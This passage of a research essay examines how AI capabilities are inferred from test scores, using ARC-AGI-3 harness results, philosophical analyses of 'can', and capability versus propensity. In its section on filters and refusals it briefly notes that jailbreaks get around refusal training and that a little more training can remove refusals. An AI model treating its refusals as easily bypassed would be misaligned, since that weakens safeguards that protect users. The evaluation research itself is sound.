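# Capability as a latent quantity: inferring what an AI model can do from how it behaves under test

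## What a capability claim says and what a test observes

A *capability* of an AI model is something it could do under suitable conditions, such as adding numbers or finding a flaw in a piece of software. Developers, regulators and researchers want to know which capabilities a model has, often before anyone puts it to use, and they find out mostly by testing it. A test measures *performance*, which is what the model did on one occasion with particular software and settings. A model may fail at a task it would have managed with a clearer question, or pass for reasons that have little to do with the skill being tested. Testers therefore have to infer a model's capabilities from its performance, because they can't observe them directly.

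Several fields bear on that inference. Philosophers have long debated what "can" means. Psychologists who measure human abilities have built statistical models for *latent* quantities, which researchers do not observe directly but estimate from answers to test questions. Machine-learning researchers have gathered much evidence on *elicitation*, the effort to get a model to show what it can do.

### One model, two scores

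On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of AI, published results for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on a test named ARC-AGI-3. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives headline scores of 62.7% when a program called the Standard harness connects the model to the test, and 99.9% when a program called the Provider Adapter harness does.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim by experiment. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes each game as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player presses one of a few keys or selects a cell, sees how the grid changes, and acts again. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed at first sight. Astra's scores come from 55 games that the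 foundation withholds from the public.

ARC Prize scores each completed level by dividing the number of actions a typical successful human took by the number the model took, then squaring the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human earns a quarter of the credit for that level. Later levels carry more weight. A model could therefore score 62.7%, as Astra did, by failing some levels or by finishing most of them using more actions than necessary, so the score is not the percentage of games it finished.

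The two harnesses differed in what Astra retained between moves. A language model has no memory between requests, so a program has to send it the current grid, collect its move, and determine how much of the history to include in the next request. Under the Standard harness, Astra retained only the notes it wrote in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter also preserved the hidden reasoning Astra produced before each reply, and it condensed long histories into summaries (compaction).

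OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) examines attempts by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, and it gives a score only for the two changes together, so the share of each is unknown. Still, ARC Prize's own runs of Astra are consistent with the improvement.

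The headline pair also differs in a second respect, which is easy to miss. The 62.7% comes from a run at the "max" setting for reasoning effort, which governs how much a model works through a problem before it replies, and the 99.9% from a run at "high". ARC Prize published the whole grid:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
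| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At equal effort, then, the gap is about 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". Oddly, Astra did worse in the Standard column with low effort than with none. Some of that may be luck, since ARC Prize's policy is to use a single test run rather than average over several.

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison, because every provider's model runs through the same minimal interface. It treats the Provider Adapter score as a measure of how well a model does with the memory features its own developer built for it. Many readers missed this distinction. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9%, a Provider Adapter score, was compared with Sol's 7.8%, a Standard score, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same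 comparison. Astra's lead is still large on the Standard harness, where it scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%.

### The parts of a test

A much smaller task makes the working parts easier to see. Suppose someone wants to know whether a model can add two-digit numbers.

The *model* is the trained network, identified by its architecture and its *weights*, the numbers set by training. It takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and computes only a score for every token that might come next. To get an answer, the tester writes a *prompt*, such as "What is 47 + 38?", and picks a *sampling* rule that turns the scores into text. Suppose the model gives "85" a probability of 0.7 and spreads the rest over wrong answers. With the same weights and the same question, the model is right every time if the rule always takes the most likely token, but wrong about three times in ten if the rule draws at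 random in proportion to the probabilities.

The tester can also put more into the prompt. *Few-shot examples* are solved sums placed before the question to show what sort of answer to give. A request for a *chain of thought* leads the model to write out its steps (7 and 8 make 15, carry the 1) before answering. The tester can also supply *tools*, such as a calculator, but this requires software that detects the model's request, runs the calculator and returns the result. This software is called a *scaffold* or *harness*, and the model together with its surrounding software, tools and settings is called a *system*. More drastically, the tester can use *fine-tuning*, which means training the network further, perhaps on a few thousand sums. This changes the weights, so strictly speaking the tester is then testing a different model.

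A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. It might contain 500 of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. The *score* is the share of answers that the marker accepts, so it depends partly on the choice of marking rule. A program that looks only for digits will reject "eighty-five" even when that is the right answer.

In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) sort the same parts under headings that suit published evaluations. They separate a system's identity conditions, such as its architecture, version and any fine-tuning, from its operational context, which includes sampling settings, tools and the compute budget. They give prompt technique and metric their own headings. The *elicitation regime* is everything that the tester fixes and that can change the result. In the Astra case, ARC Prize changed one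 part of the regime, the harness, and kept the model the same.

### Where the model stops and the conditions start

With a calculator, almost any current model will get all 8,100 sums right, and most people would credit that result to the whole system rather than the network. The sampling rule is harder to classify. The network can't give an answer without one, so it makes some sense to count the rule as part of the model.

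Philosophical work on model evaluation offers a rule that counts whatever stays fixed across all evaluations of a model as part of the model, and whatever evaluators vary as a condition. The line between the two is then partly a convention, and it depends on what evaluators can vary. Outsiders usually reach a commercial model through its developer's servers, and they can't control or even see everything that happens there. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper acknowledges that although ARC Prize gives models no tools, a model could be using its own tools on the developer's side, where testers can't see them.

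The line also shifts over time. The same paper describes how chain of thought began as an extra that outside researchers wrapped around the model GPT-3, then became an internal project at OpenAI, and finally reached customers as part of a model, o1. Retained reasoning seems to be partway through the same transition. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with it, while ARC Prize switches it on and off.

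However, this rule can mistake evaluators' habits for features of the model. If every evaluator had happened to discard Astra's reasoning between moves, the rule would have counted forgetfulness as a feature of Astra, and nobody would have had reason to doubt the 99.9%. Counting only the network as the model at least makes it clear that the results also depend on everything else.

A convention of this sort changes the wording of a claim but not the facts. "Astra, with its reasoning retained, scores above 96% at every effort setting" is true wherever the line is drawn. The convention only determines whether "Astra can do this" needs the qualifier "with its reasoning retained".

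The line between model and harness matters because a harness can contain a good part of the solution. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses with three of the public games in mind, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of them. On another game, it scored 0.0% either way. ARC Prize worries that a score like the 97.1% measures the human intelligence that went into the harness. That concern applies less to the Provider Adapter, which keeps and condenses Astra's own output and contains no strategy for these games.

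### The argument from test to capability

The general argument behind all this has four premises.

1. A capability claim concerns what a model would do across a range of conditions.
2. A test yields finitely many outputs under particular conditions.
3. Those outputs depend on the conditions as well as on the capability.
4. Every test fixes some conditions, and no choice of them is neutral.

A capability claim based on a test is an inference that requires assumptions about how the test elicited the model's behavior.

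Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, reach much the same conclusion from the statistical side. They argue that treating a benchmark score as evidence of capability presupposes a theory of what it means to be capable at the task, even though benchmark results are taken for direct measurements.

A capability claim covers more than the cases tested. "This model can add two-digit numbers" covers sums that nobody has given the model, and it still applies when a user types "plus" instead of "+". How wide a range of conditions the claim must cover depends on the analysis of "can", which philosophers dispute. A tester might reject this broad reading and define the capability as the test score. Nothing would then need to be inferred, but the claim would describe only one round of testing. It would be of little use to a regulator who wants to know what will happen after release, when other people run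 the model in their own harnesses.

The second premise is close to trivial, and by itself it adds only sampling error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. If a model gets 70% of 500 randomly chosen sums right, the standard error is about two percentage points; with 2,000 sums, it is about one.

More questions do not help with the third. Jo and Wilson write the result on question *i* as

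$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the observed result and $\theta_i$ is the model's underlying capability on that question. The next terms are systematic shifts: $s$ comes from the phrasing, $r$ from settings such as the randomness of sampling, and $g$ from context such as standing instructions to the model. The dots stand for any other shifts, and $\epsilon_i$ is random error. Only the random error averages out. Suppose a model can do 90% of sums, but a badly chosen prompt lowers its score by 20 points. A test of 2,000 sums will give a figure very near 70%, with narrow error bars. The tester can't tell from these answers whether the model is this one or a weaker one that can do only 70% of sums and is unaffected by the prompt.

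Also, $\theta_i$ has no definite value until someone specifies where the shifts are zero. For phrasing, Jo and Wilson stipulate that the shifts average to zero over all the natural ways of putting a question. This is the kind of assumption about the regime mentioned in the conclusion, and the usual benchmark cannot check it because its makers write only one phrasing per question.

The equation also oversimplifies by adding up the shifts as if each had a fixed size. In Astra's results, the effect of reasoning effort depends on the harness. Going from no effort to the maximum adds 27.5 points under the Standard harness but 1.9 under the Provider Adapter, partly because a score of 96.7% has little room to rise. Even so, a tester who measured the effect under one harness and assumed it would be the same under the other would have been badly wrong.

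People are most likely to resist the fourth premise, and the Standard harness is their best case. It gives every model the same interface and the same short instruction, which begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's July results by saying that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. That is a good reason to use one interface, but the same interface can still put some models at a disadvantage. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it may well lower their scores more than those of a model that puts most of its thinking into visible notes.

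Comparing the model with people does not identify a neutral setting either. ARC Prize also ran Astra with a sandbox for writing and running code, and it treats those results as the joint performance of model and tools, partly because the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad. That is reasonable, but the human players remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, while Astra under the Standard harness retained only the thoughts it had written down.

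Small practical decisions are also part of the regime. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model on any level once it has used five times the human median number of actions. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the effect on scores negligible, which is right, because a level that takes five times the human count earns only 4%. But the cut-off also prevents the test from showing whether the model would ever have finished the level.

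Capability is still knowable. Each of Astra's scores is good evidence of how it does on unfamiliar games of this type with the harness used. Assumptions about the regime can also be tested. ARC Prize refuted the assumption that the Standard harness let Astra show nearly everything it could do by swapping the harness.

Capability is still not arbitrary, because once a tester has chosen a regime, and with it the question to be tested, the model's behaviour determines the answer. Two people who disagree about whether Astra "can" play these games may accept all twelve figures in the table and differ only over which conditions should count. A buyer who plans to run Astra through OpenAI's own software has reason to look at the right-hand column if the work resembles closed puzzle games with fixed rules. ARC Prize itself warns that such games do not capture the open-endedness of the real world.

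## When it is true that a model can do something

The meaning of "can" determines which conditions should count when someone claims that a model can do a task. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose a definition for AI models that draws on a long debate about human abilities. They use "model" to mean only the trained network, and they treat everything else in a test, from the prompt to the harness, as *background conditions*. Their definition is fairly complicated because simpler ones fail, so it is easiest to start with those.

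### One success

Harding and Sharadin reject the simplest definition of capability, on which a model can do anything it has done once. Their counterexample is an imaginary model named UNIFORM, which picks every token at random from its vocabulary, with equal chances, whatever the input. If the vocabulary holds 100,000 tokens and "57" is one of them, UNIFORM will begin its reply to "What is 23 + 34?" with "57" about once in 100,000 attempts, even though it cannot add. It also cannot write software, although it could in principle output any text that a real language model could, including a working program. A particular text of only ten tokens would turn up about once in 10<sup>50</sup> attempts.

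"Can" may describe what could happen or what an agent is able to do, and because of this ambiguity we may be inclined to think that if UNIFORM did output "57", it must have been able to. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, imagine a small child, Susie, who has never got a dart to stick in the board but offers to take her parent's turn at darts. It can happen that Susie hits the bullseye, but it is not clearly true that she is able to hit it. A capability claim about a model is a claim about what it is able to do. *Abilities and Success* (2019) connects the two senses of "can" by tying ability to what will happen if the agent acts, so while it is unsettled how Susie's throw would come out, the claim that she is able to hit the bullseye has no definite truth value.

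A better definition therefore requires reliable success across a range of questions. How reliable the model must be depends on the task. A model that gets 70% of sums right is bad at addition, but even one instance of hate speech may matter to a developer worried about it.

### Success under some conditions

Reliability under one set of conditions is still the wrong requirement. Harding and Sharadin describe a man named Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the skill and will do well again when someone turns on the lights. Cognitive scientists distinguish a person's performance from their *competence*, the internal basis of the skill. A badly worded prompt may similarly cause a language model to fail at a task it can do.

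This suggests the *existential analysis*, on which a model can do a task if it succeeds reliably under at least one set of background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think most machine-learning practitioners have something like this in mind. The analysis gives a sensible result for Astra, whose success with the Provider Adapter shows what it can do even if it does badly with another harness.

The existential analysis is too easy to satisfy. Suppose a model memorised the answers to a benchmark's 500 sums during training, as models sometimes do with real test questions. It would succeed reliably on the benchmark but fail on most of the other 7,600 pairs of two-digit numbers. A defender of the analysis could reply that the model has to be reliable on all 8,100 pairs. That seems right. It also implies, reasonably, that a model that had memorised all 8,100 answers could add two-digit numbers,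 because memorisation is a problem only when it leaves some cases out. Harding and Sharadin similarly accept that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase in existence, he would be able to detect forgeries.

A prompt that contains the answer is harder to deal with. Harding and Sharadin use the term *prompting strategy* for any rule that turns a question into an input for the model. An ordinary strategy turns the pair (23, 34) into "What is 23 + 34?" But the existential analysis also allows a strategy that first works out the sum and then writes "Output 57. What is 23 + 34?" Any model that can copy a number will get all 8,100 sums right this way. The analysis would then imply that the model can add, and that it can do any other task to which the tester already knows the answer. The harnesses built with particular ARC-AGI-3 games in mind raise a milder form of this problem.

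### Success when the model tries

In both counterexamples the model gets the right sum by coincidence, while doing something other than adding. Harding and Sharadin exclude such coincidences with an idea from the free-will debate. G. E. Moore proposed in 1912 that people can do whatever they would do if they chose to (Kittle, 2023, *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*). Later philosophers replaced choosing with trying.

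Harding and Sharadin adapt this *conditional analysis* to models. On their account, a model can do a task if and only if, under at least one set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across the questions when it "tries". A model counts as trying when the best explanation of its output is that the model is directed at the task. Trying in this sense does not imply that the model has intentions or a will.

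One explanation is better than another if it better predicts what would have happened had things been different. This gives Harding and Sharadin a behavioural test for trying, with two parts:

1. The output changes when the tester changes the input in a way that matters to the task.
2. The output stays the same when the tester changes the input in a way that does not matter to the task.

They apply it to three prompts, each of which yields the answer 57. One is just the question "What is 23 + 34?" The other two are tricks that put an instruction before the question. The table gives the outputs to expect from a model that follows instructions and can add.

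| Instruction before the question | Original answer | After changing 23 to 24 | After changing "+" to "plus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 58 | 57 |
| "Whatever I ask, output 57." | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| "Whatever I ask, output a random number between 50 and 60." | 57 | A new random number | A new random number |

With no instruction, the output passes both parts. With the first trick, it fails part 1 because the model gives the same answer to a different sum. Repeating the number in the instruction explains the output better, and the tester can check this by changing the 57 in the instruction and seeing whether the output changes to match. With the second trick, the output fails part 2 because rewording the question should not change the answer to a sum.

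One change of wording is not enough, however. A model that picks at random from the eleven whole numbers from 50 to 60 has a one-in-eleven chance of repeating 57 and passing part 2 by luck. With three rewordings, the chance falls to one in 1,331.

An output can pass the test and still be wrong, which is intended, since a model may try to add and fail. But taken literally, the two parts also count a model that always multiplies as attempting addition. Such a model answers "782" to the original question, changes its answer when 23 becomes 24, and keeps it when "+" becomes "plus". Harding and Sharadin's broader advice is to exclude a rival explanation by finding a change for which it and the intended explanation predict different answers. Replacing 23 + 34 with 22 + 35 does this, because the sum stays at 57 but the product falls to 770.

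Harding and Sharadin acknowledge other limits to the test. In translation, almost any change to a sentence matters to the task, so a tester may find no irrelevant changes to make. Even when such changes exist, it can be hard to say how much rewording is enough to rule out a memorised answer. They offer the test as one way to apply their definition and expect some cases to require looking inside the network.

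### Using the definition in a test

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a protocol for evaluators:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and generate many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions.
3. Under each set, put every question to the model and record the output.
4. Check each output with a test for trying that was fixed in advance, and discard the outputs that were not attempts.
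5. If the model succeeds reliably on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions, conclude that it can do the task. Otherwise, conclude that it cannot.

Suppose a model is given 500 sums, refuses or changes the subject on 200, and gets 285 of the other 300 right. An ordinary benchmark would score it at 57%. The protocol scores it at 95%, because it excludes the 200 non-attempts.

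Discarding outputs can make the success rate misleading. If the model attempted only sums that involve no carrying, 95% would be a poor guide to how well it adds in general. Harding and Sharadin therefore warn against drawing conclusions from a narrow range of attempts. The last step also goes further than the evidence allows when it concludes that a model lacks a capability. The definition covers every possible set of conditions, but an evaluator can try only some of them, and a model that fails under those may succeed under others.

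Separating attempts from successes is useful for more than deciding whether a model can do a task. Harding and Sharadin suggest that few-shot examples work partly by getting the model to try the intended task, whereas a chain of thought makes it more likely to succeed once it tries. This is an interpretation rather than an experimental finding, but evaluators could check it by counting attempts and successes separately. Researchers who study *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's training to refuse, already do something similar when they record whether a reply is a reasonable attempt at the forbidden request.

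### Filters and refusals

Many commercial systems pass a model's output through a content filter before showing it to the user. If a perfect filter blocked all the hate speech a model wrote, the system could no longer produce hate speech, but the network would be the same as before. Under the conditional analysis, the filter is a background condition, and without it the model still succeeds when it tries. Philosophers call such an ability *masked*. In the same way, thick bubble wrap stops people from breaking a vase without making them less able to break vases.

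Refusal training is harder to classify because it changes the network. Developers often train a model further on human judgements of which replies are better (reinforcement learning from human feedback), after which it refuses many harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin give reasons to think that this mostly changes how often the model tries, rather than what it can do. The training is small compared with the training that came before it, and the usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's outputs. Jailbreaks can get around the refusals, and a little more training can remove them.

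Suppose refusal training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. Most people would say this model can't produce hate speech. The conditional analysis seems to imply that it can, since it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether that conditional has a definite truth value when "trying" means so little. Their protocol would not settle the matter, because it would discard every output, leaving no attempts to judge.

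This is a version of an objection that Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer made in the 1960s to conditional analyses of human ability. In Lehrer's example, as Kittle presents it, Larry has a pathological aversion to red candy. If he tried to take a piece from the bowl in front of him, he would succeed, but his aversion makes him unable to try, so it seems that he can't take one.

Harding and Sharadin point to a repair by Mandelkern and colleagues, who add a second action to the analysis. On their view, someone can do a thing if there is some *practically available* action, possibly a different one, such that they would do the thing if they tried that action. For example, people who try to breathe normally tend to breathe oddly, but they can breathe normally by trying to do something else, such as working on a paper.

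Roughly, an action is practically available to someone if they could reasonably choose it as a way to reach their goal. Normally they must also know that it would achieve the goal. Mandelkern and colleagues illustrate this with Lizzie, who faces a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize. She can press the winning button, but it's not clearly true that she can win the prize, because she doesn't know which button it is. Her position is a little like that of UNIFORM, which has the right token in its vocabulary but no way to pick it out. Larry does know how to take a candy, but Mandelkern and colleagues argue that his phobia may mean that taking one isn't practically available to him.

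Kittle objects that this does not rescue the analysis, because people can have a phobia without realising it. Suppose Larry is unaware of his, thinks the matter over and reasonably decides to take a candy, but still can't bring himself to try. Taking a candy is then available in the required sense, so the repaired analysis wrongly implies that he can take one.

Kittle also presents a more general dilemma. In these theories, trying to do something is simply acting, rather than a special kind of act. So an extra condition that correctly captured the ability to try would already be an account of the ability to act, and the conditional would be superfluous. If the condition doesn't capture the ability to try, there will still be counterexamples like Larry's. Kittle adds that the repair makes no sense for things without minds, such as an asteroid, which can cause a mass extinction but can't settle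 on doing so.

How far this applies to language models depends on what "available" means for them. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to a model, under given conditions and with a given input, to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as carrying it out. This definition doesn't require the model to deliberate, so Kittle's point about minds does little to weaken it. It also implies, as expected, that hate speech is almost entirely unavailable to the perfectly trained model, which has almost no chance of attempting it under any conditions.

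Kittle's dilemma also looks less damaging here, because the conditional is not superfluous: it distinguishes a model that seldom tries from one that often fails. Suppose a model attempts one sum in ten and gets 95% of its attempts right. It would score only 9.5% under a definition based solely on the probability of a correct answer.

The probability measure needs a cut-off. The standard formula for turning a network's scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so every attempt is available to some tiny degree. Any choice of cut-off makes what a model can do depend partly on how likely it is to try, which the conditional was supposed to set aside.

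### Capabilities that behaviour cannot tell apart

A behavioural test also cannot distinguish between two capabilities that produce the same outputs under all conditions. Philosophers have argued, for example, over whether language models understand sentences or only track which words tend to occur together. If both kinds of model would respond identically to every possible input, a tester could not tell them apart by changing the wording. Harding and Sharadin accept this and suggest looking at how the model represents its input internally.

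A model that adds and a model that has memorised all 8,100 two-digit sums are indistinguishable on those sums, but 123 + 456 would tell them apart. A tester who cares only about two-digit sums can ignore the difference, but one who wants to predict how a model will handle larger numbers has to include some in the test or examine the network.

### General and specific ability

People often seem to disagree about an ability when they are making different claims. *Agents' Abilities* (Jaster, 2020) gives the example of Fred, a practised gymnast with a broken arm. Fred has the *general* ability to do a handstand, given his muscles and sense of balance, but he lacks the *specific* ability to do one now. For Jaster, the two claims differ only in which facts they hold fixed. The specific claim holds the break fixed, while the general claim leaves the state of his arm open.

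The same distinction applies to models. Harding and Sharadin describe *deployment-specific* abilities, for which the evaluator holds fixed everything that will be fixed in use. On a commercial website, the user can usually change the prompt but not the sampling rule or the content filter. So a model behind a perfect filter keeps its general ability to write hate speech but lacks the deployment-specific one. It is also possible to have a specific ability without the general one. If Kevin worked for an auctioneer who showed him only vases he had memorised, he could do the job well without a general ability to detect forgeries.

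Mandelkern and colleagues define general ability roughly as what someone can do under normal conditions. The person must have the specific ability in a suitable proportion of normal situations. Kittle doubts that there is always a set of normal conditions to appeal to. Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty only while listening to classical music. Both have the ability, but no single set of conditions lets both succeed.

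One model may need worked examples in the prompt, while another does better without them. Harding and Sharadin's definition requires only that some set of conditions works, so it allows a different set for each model, and they argue that fair comparisons should do the same. The definition is less useful to someone who will give both models the same prompt and wants to know which will do better.

### From a yes or no to a rate

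The definitions so far give a yes-or-no answer, but evaluators mostly want to know how capable a model is. If one model gets 99% of its attempted sums right and another gets 85%, both may count as able to add under the conditional analysis. This is because the word "reliably" implies a threshold without stating it, and the analysis doesn't distinguish between models above that threshold.

Jaster builds her account around the proportion itself. A person has an ability if they succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do the thing. She calls this proportion the *modal success rate*:

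$$v = \frac{P}{I}$$

Here $I$ is the number of relevant possible situations in which the person intends to do it, and $P$ is the number of those in which they succeed. The threshold for "can" varies with the context, but the success rate $P/I$ gives degrees of ability.

Jaster distinguishes the modal success rate from a *track record*, which is the share of a person's actual attempts that succeeded. A track record is only evidence of the modal rate, much as a benchmark score is only evidence of a capability. Testers can't observe the modal rate itself, but they can build a longer track record for a model than for a darts player, because they can put thousands of questions to exactly the same network without tiring it or teaching it anything.

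Counting successes leaves out how good each one is. One pianist may get through a piece every time but badly, while another plays it beautifully on half of the occasions. Jaster sketches a combined measure:

$$SR = mR + nA$$

$R$ stands for reliability and $A$ for the average quality of the performances. The weights $m$ and $n$ reflect how much each matters in the context. She calls this a toy model and does not suggest that people calculate with it. But benchmark makers do have to choose such weights. ARC-AGI-3 combines reliability and quality by giving less credit for a level completed in more moves than a person would need.

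Jaster's account also answers the Chisholm and Lehrer objection. Someone in a coma can't raise an arm, although they would raise it if they intended to. If the coma is held fixed, there are no relevant situations in which they intend to, so $I$ is zero and the ratio is undefined. Without a sufficiently high proportion, they don't have the ability. The same reasoning applies to the perfectly trained model, with trying in place of intending. Its refusals result from its weights, which are fixed in any claim about that model, so there are no relevant situations in which it tries. The network from before the training has different weights and may well have the ability that the trained one lacks.

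A model's success rate depends heavily on which situations count as relevant. Suppose a model gets 95% of sums right with one prompt and 5% with each of nine others. If all ten prompts are equally relevant, its success rate is 14%. Harding and Sharadin's definition is based on performance under the best conditions, so the model would count as able to add, as long as it is really adding when it succeeds.

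Both figures can be useful, so this report uses a separate term for each. A *regime-relative capability* is the success rate a model would show on a class of tasks under one stated elicitation regime. A *best-regime capability* is the highest success rate it would show under any regime in a stated set. In the example, the model has a regime-relative capability of 95% with its good prompt and 5% with each of the others, and its best-regime capability over the ten prompts is 95%. The set must exclude regimes that supply the answer, or best-regime capability would have the same problem as the existential analysis.

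### Capability and propensity

A model's *propensity* is what it tends to do, as distinct from what it could do. The two combine in an ordinary test score. If the marker gives no credit for anything but a successful attempt, then

$$\text{score} = P(\text{try}) \times P(\text{succeed} \mid \text{try})$$

A model that tries 20% of the questions and gets 95% of those right scores 19%, the same as a model that tries every question and gets 19% right. A tester can't tell the two apart from the score alone, but the first might become very useful, or very dangerous, if someone found a prompt that made it try more often.

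A propensity to try is only one kind of propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any systematic tendency, such as a bias or a taste for risk. It describes a hypothetical system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but tends to favour a certain gender or age group. The system could find the best assignment if gender and age were absent, but its bias leads it to a worse one when they are present.

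They also propose a mathematical difference between capabilities and propensities. More of a capability never lowers the chance of success, but a model can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. Each task therefore has an ideal band, and the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

In this formula $\theta$ is the strength of the model's propensity, and $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper edges of the band. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, $a$ sets how sharply success falls off at the edges, and $A$ scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. If the upper edge goes to infinity, the second $\sigma$ goes to 1 and the curve only rises, as it does for a capability.

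Suppose a model prefers red things and has to choose the pot with more money in it. With $100 in the red pot and $101 in the blue one, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. With $200 in the blue pot instead, the model can have a much stronger preference for red and still choose correctly. The model can therefore succeed at the second task across a wider range of preference strengths, although both tasks require only comparing two numbers.

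Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested the approach on six families of language models, which they pushed towards one end or the other of four tendencies: colour preference, attitude to risk, extraversion, and readiness to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge. They made the questions easy so that a lack of capability would not limit the models. A propensity estimated from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and capabilities and propensities together predicted it better than either did alone. That supports measuring the two separately, though the researchers designed the questions to bring out these tendencies, and the effect of a propensity would be harder to detect in most benchmarks.

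The design is roughly the reverse of Harding and Sharadin's protocol, in which an evaluator measures a capability by discarding the cases where the model did not try. Here the experimenters measured a propensity by choosing tasks that every model could do. Both kinds of measurement also depend on conditions. The experimenters could shift a model's propensities on purpose, so a tendency measured in one setting may be weaker or stronger in another.

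## Why neither success nor failure settles whether a capability is present

Effort is only one of the factors that can separate a model's test results from its capabilities. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what speakers know about their language, from *performance*, what they do with it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines. A native English speaker may say "I swimmed yesterday" while knowing how to conjugate "swim", and may get lost in a sentence with too many nested clauses because working memory is limited. But someone who speaks only English can't follow a sentence in Mandarin because they don't know the language.

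"Knowledge" is an awkward word for a neural network. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, avoid it by defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Performance is then how closely the system's behaviour matches that standard in an experiment. Competence may be present or absent, and the model may pass or fail, so there are four combinations. AI research offers a case of each:

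| | Passes the test | Fails the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Competence present** | A small network has a general method for modular addition and gets new sums right | A language model gets deeply nested sentences wrong until its prompt includes a few examples |
| **Competence absent** | A language model judges whether one sentence follows from another by looking for shared words | An image classifier can't tell whether two shapes are the same, even after a million training examples |

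Modular addition wraps round, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Researchers know the network in the first case has a general method because they looked inside it and found the method. A tester who has only the scores can't tell which row a model belongs in.

### Passing without the capability

In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen studied models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In the standard training data, when the second sentence is made up of words from the first, it usually follows. The standard test had the same pattern, and the models scored well on it. McCoy and colleagues then wrote pairs with the same overlap in which the second sentence does not follow, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". The models, including BERT, a leading language model of the time, mostly answered that the second sentence followed.

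Researchers call a rule a *shortcut* if it works on the test but fails on other cases of the same task. Memorised answers can produce the same misleading score. This can happen when the training data contains test questions or close copies of them, which is called *contamination*.

A shortcut is a poor method because it fails on other inputs, whether or not people use it. Millière and Rathkopf warn against dismissing a model's method merely because it differs from the human one. A network that adds by an algorithm no person would use can still add, provided the algorithm works on new sums.

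A more recent experiment shows how a success can mislead even when the test questions are new to the model. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) tested 17 models on the false-belief test, which psychologists developed for children. In a well-known version, Maxi leaves chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. His mother moves it to a green cupboard, and the child being tested has to say where Maxi will look for it. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi doesn't know about the move.

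Kouwenhoven and colleagues used 12 stories of this kind in 16 versions each, for a total of 192 items. In half of them the character is away when the object moves and so has a false belief, while in the rest the character sees it move and has a true belief. The last sentence either mentions a belief ("John thinks the wine is in the...") or describes an action ("John goes to get the wine from the..."). The order in which the stories mention the two places is balanced, so a model gains nothing by always picking the one mentioned last. The model's answer is whichever place it gives the higher probability as the next word. The researchers also searched the public training data of the OLMo 2 family and did not find the stories.

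The 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 model got 94% of the false-belief items right when the last sentence used "thinks". People get 83% of false-belief questions right. A tester who used only false-belief items with this wording would probably conclude that the model tracks what characters believe. But the model got only 19% of the true-belief items with the same wording right, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

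The reason is easier to see if we convert the scores into how often each model chose the object's old place, which is the right answer only if the character missed the move. A model that tracked beliefs perfectly would always choose the old place when the character missed the move and never when the character saw it, a difference of 100 percentage points.

| OLMo 2 model | Last sentence | Chose old place, character missed the move | Chose old place, character saw the move | Difference |
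|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | thinks | 56% | 31% | 25 points |
| 7 billion | goes | 4% | 0% | 4 points |
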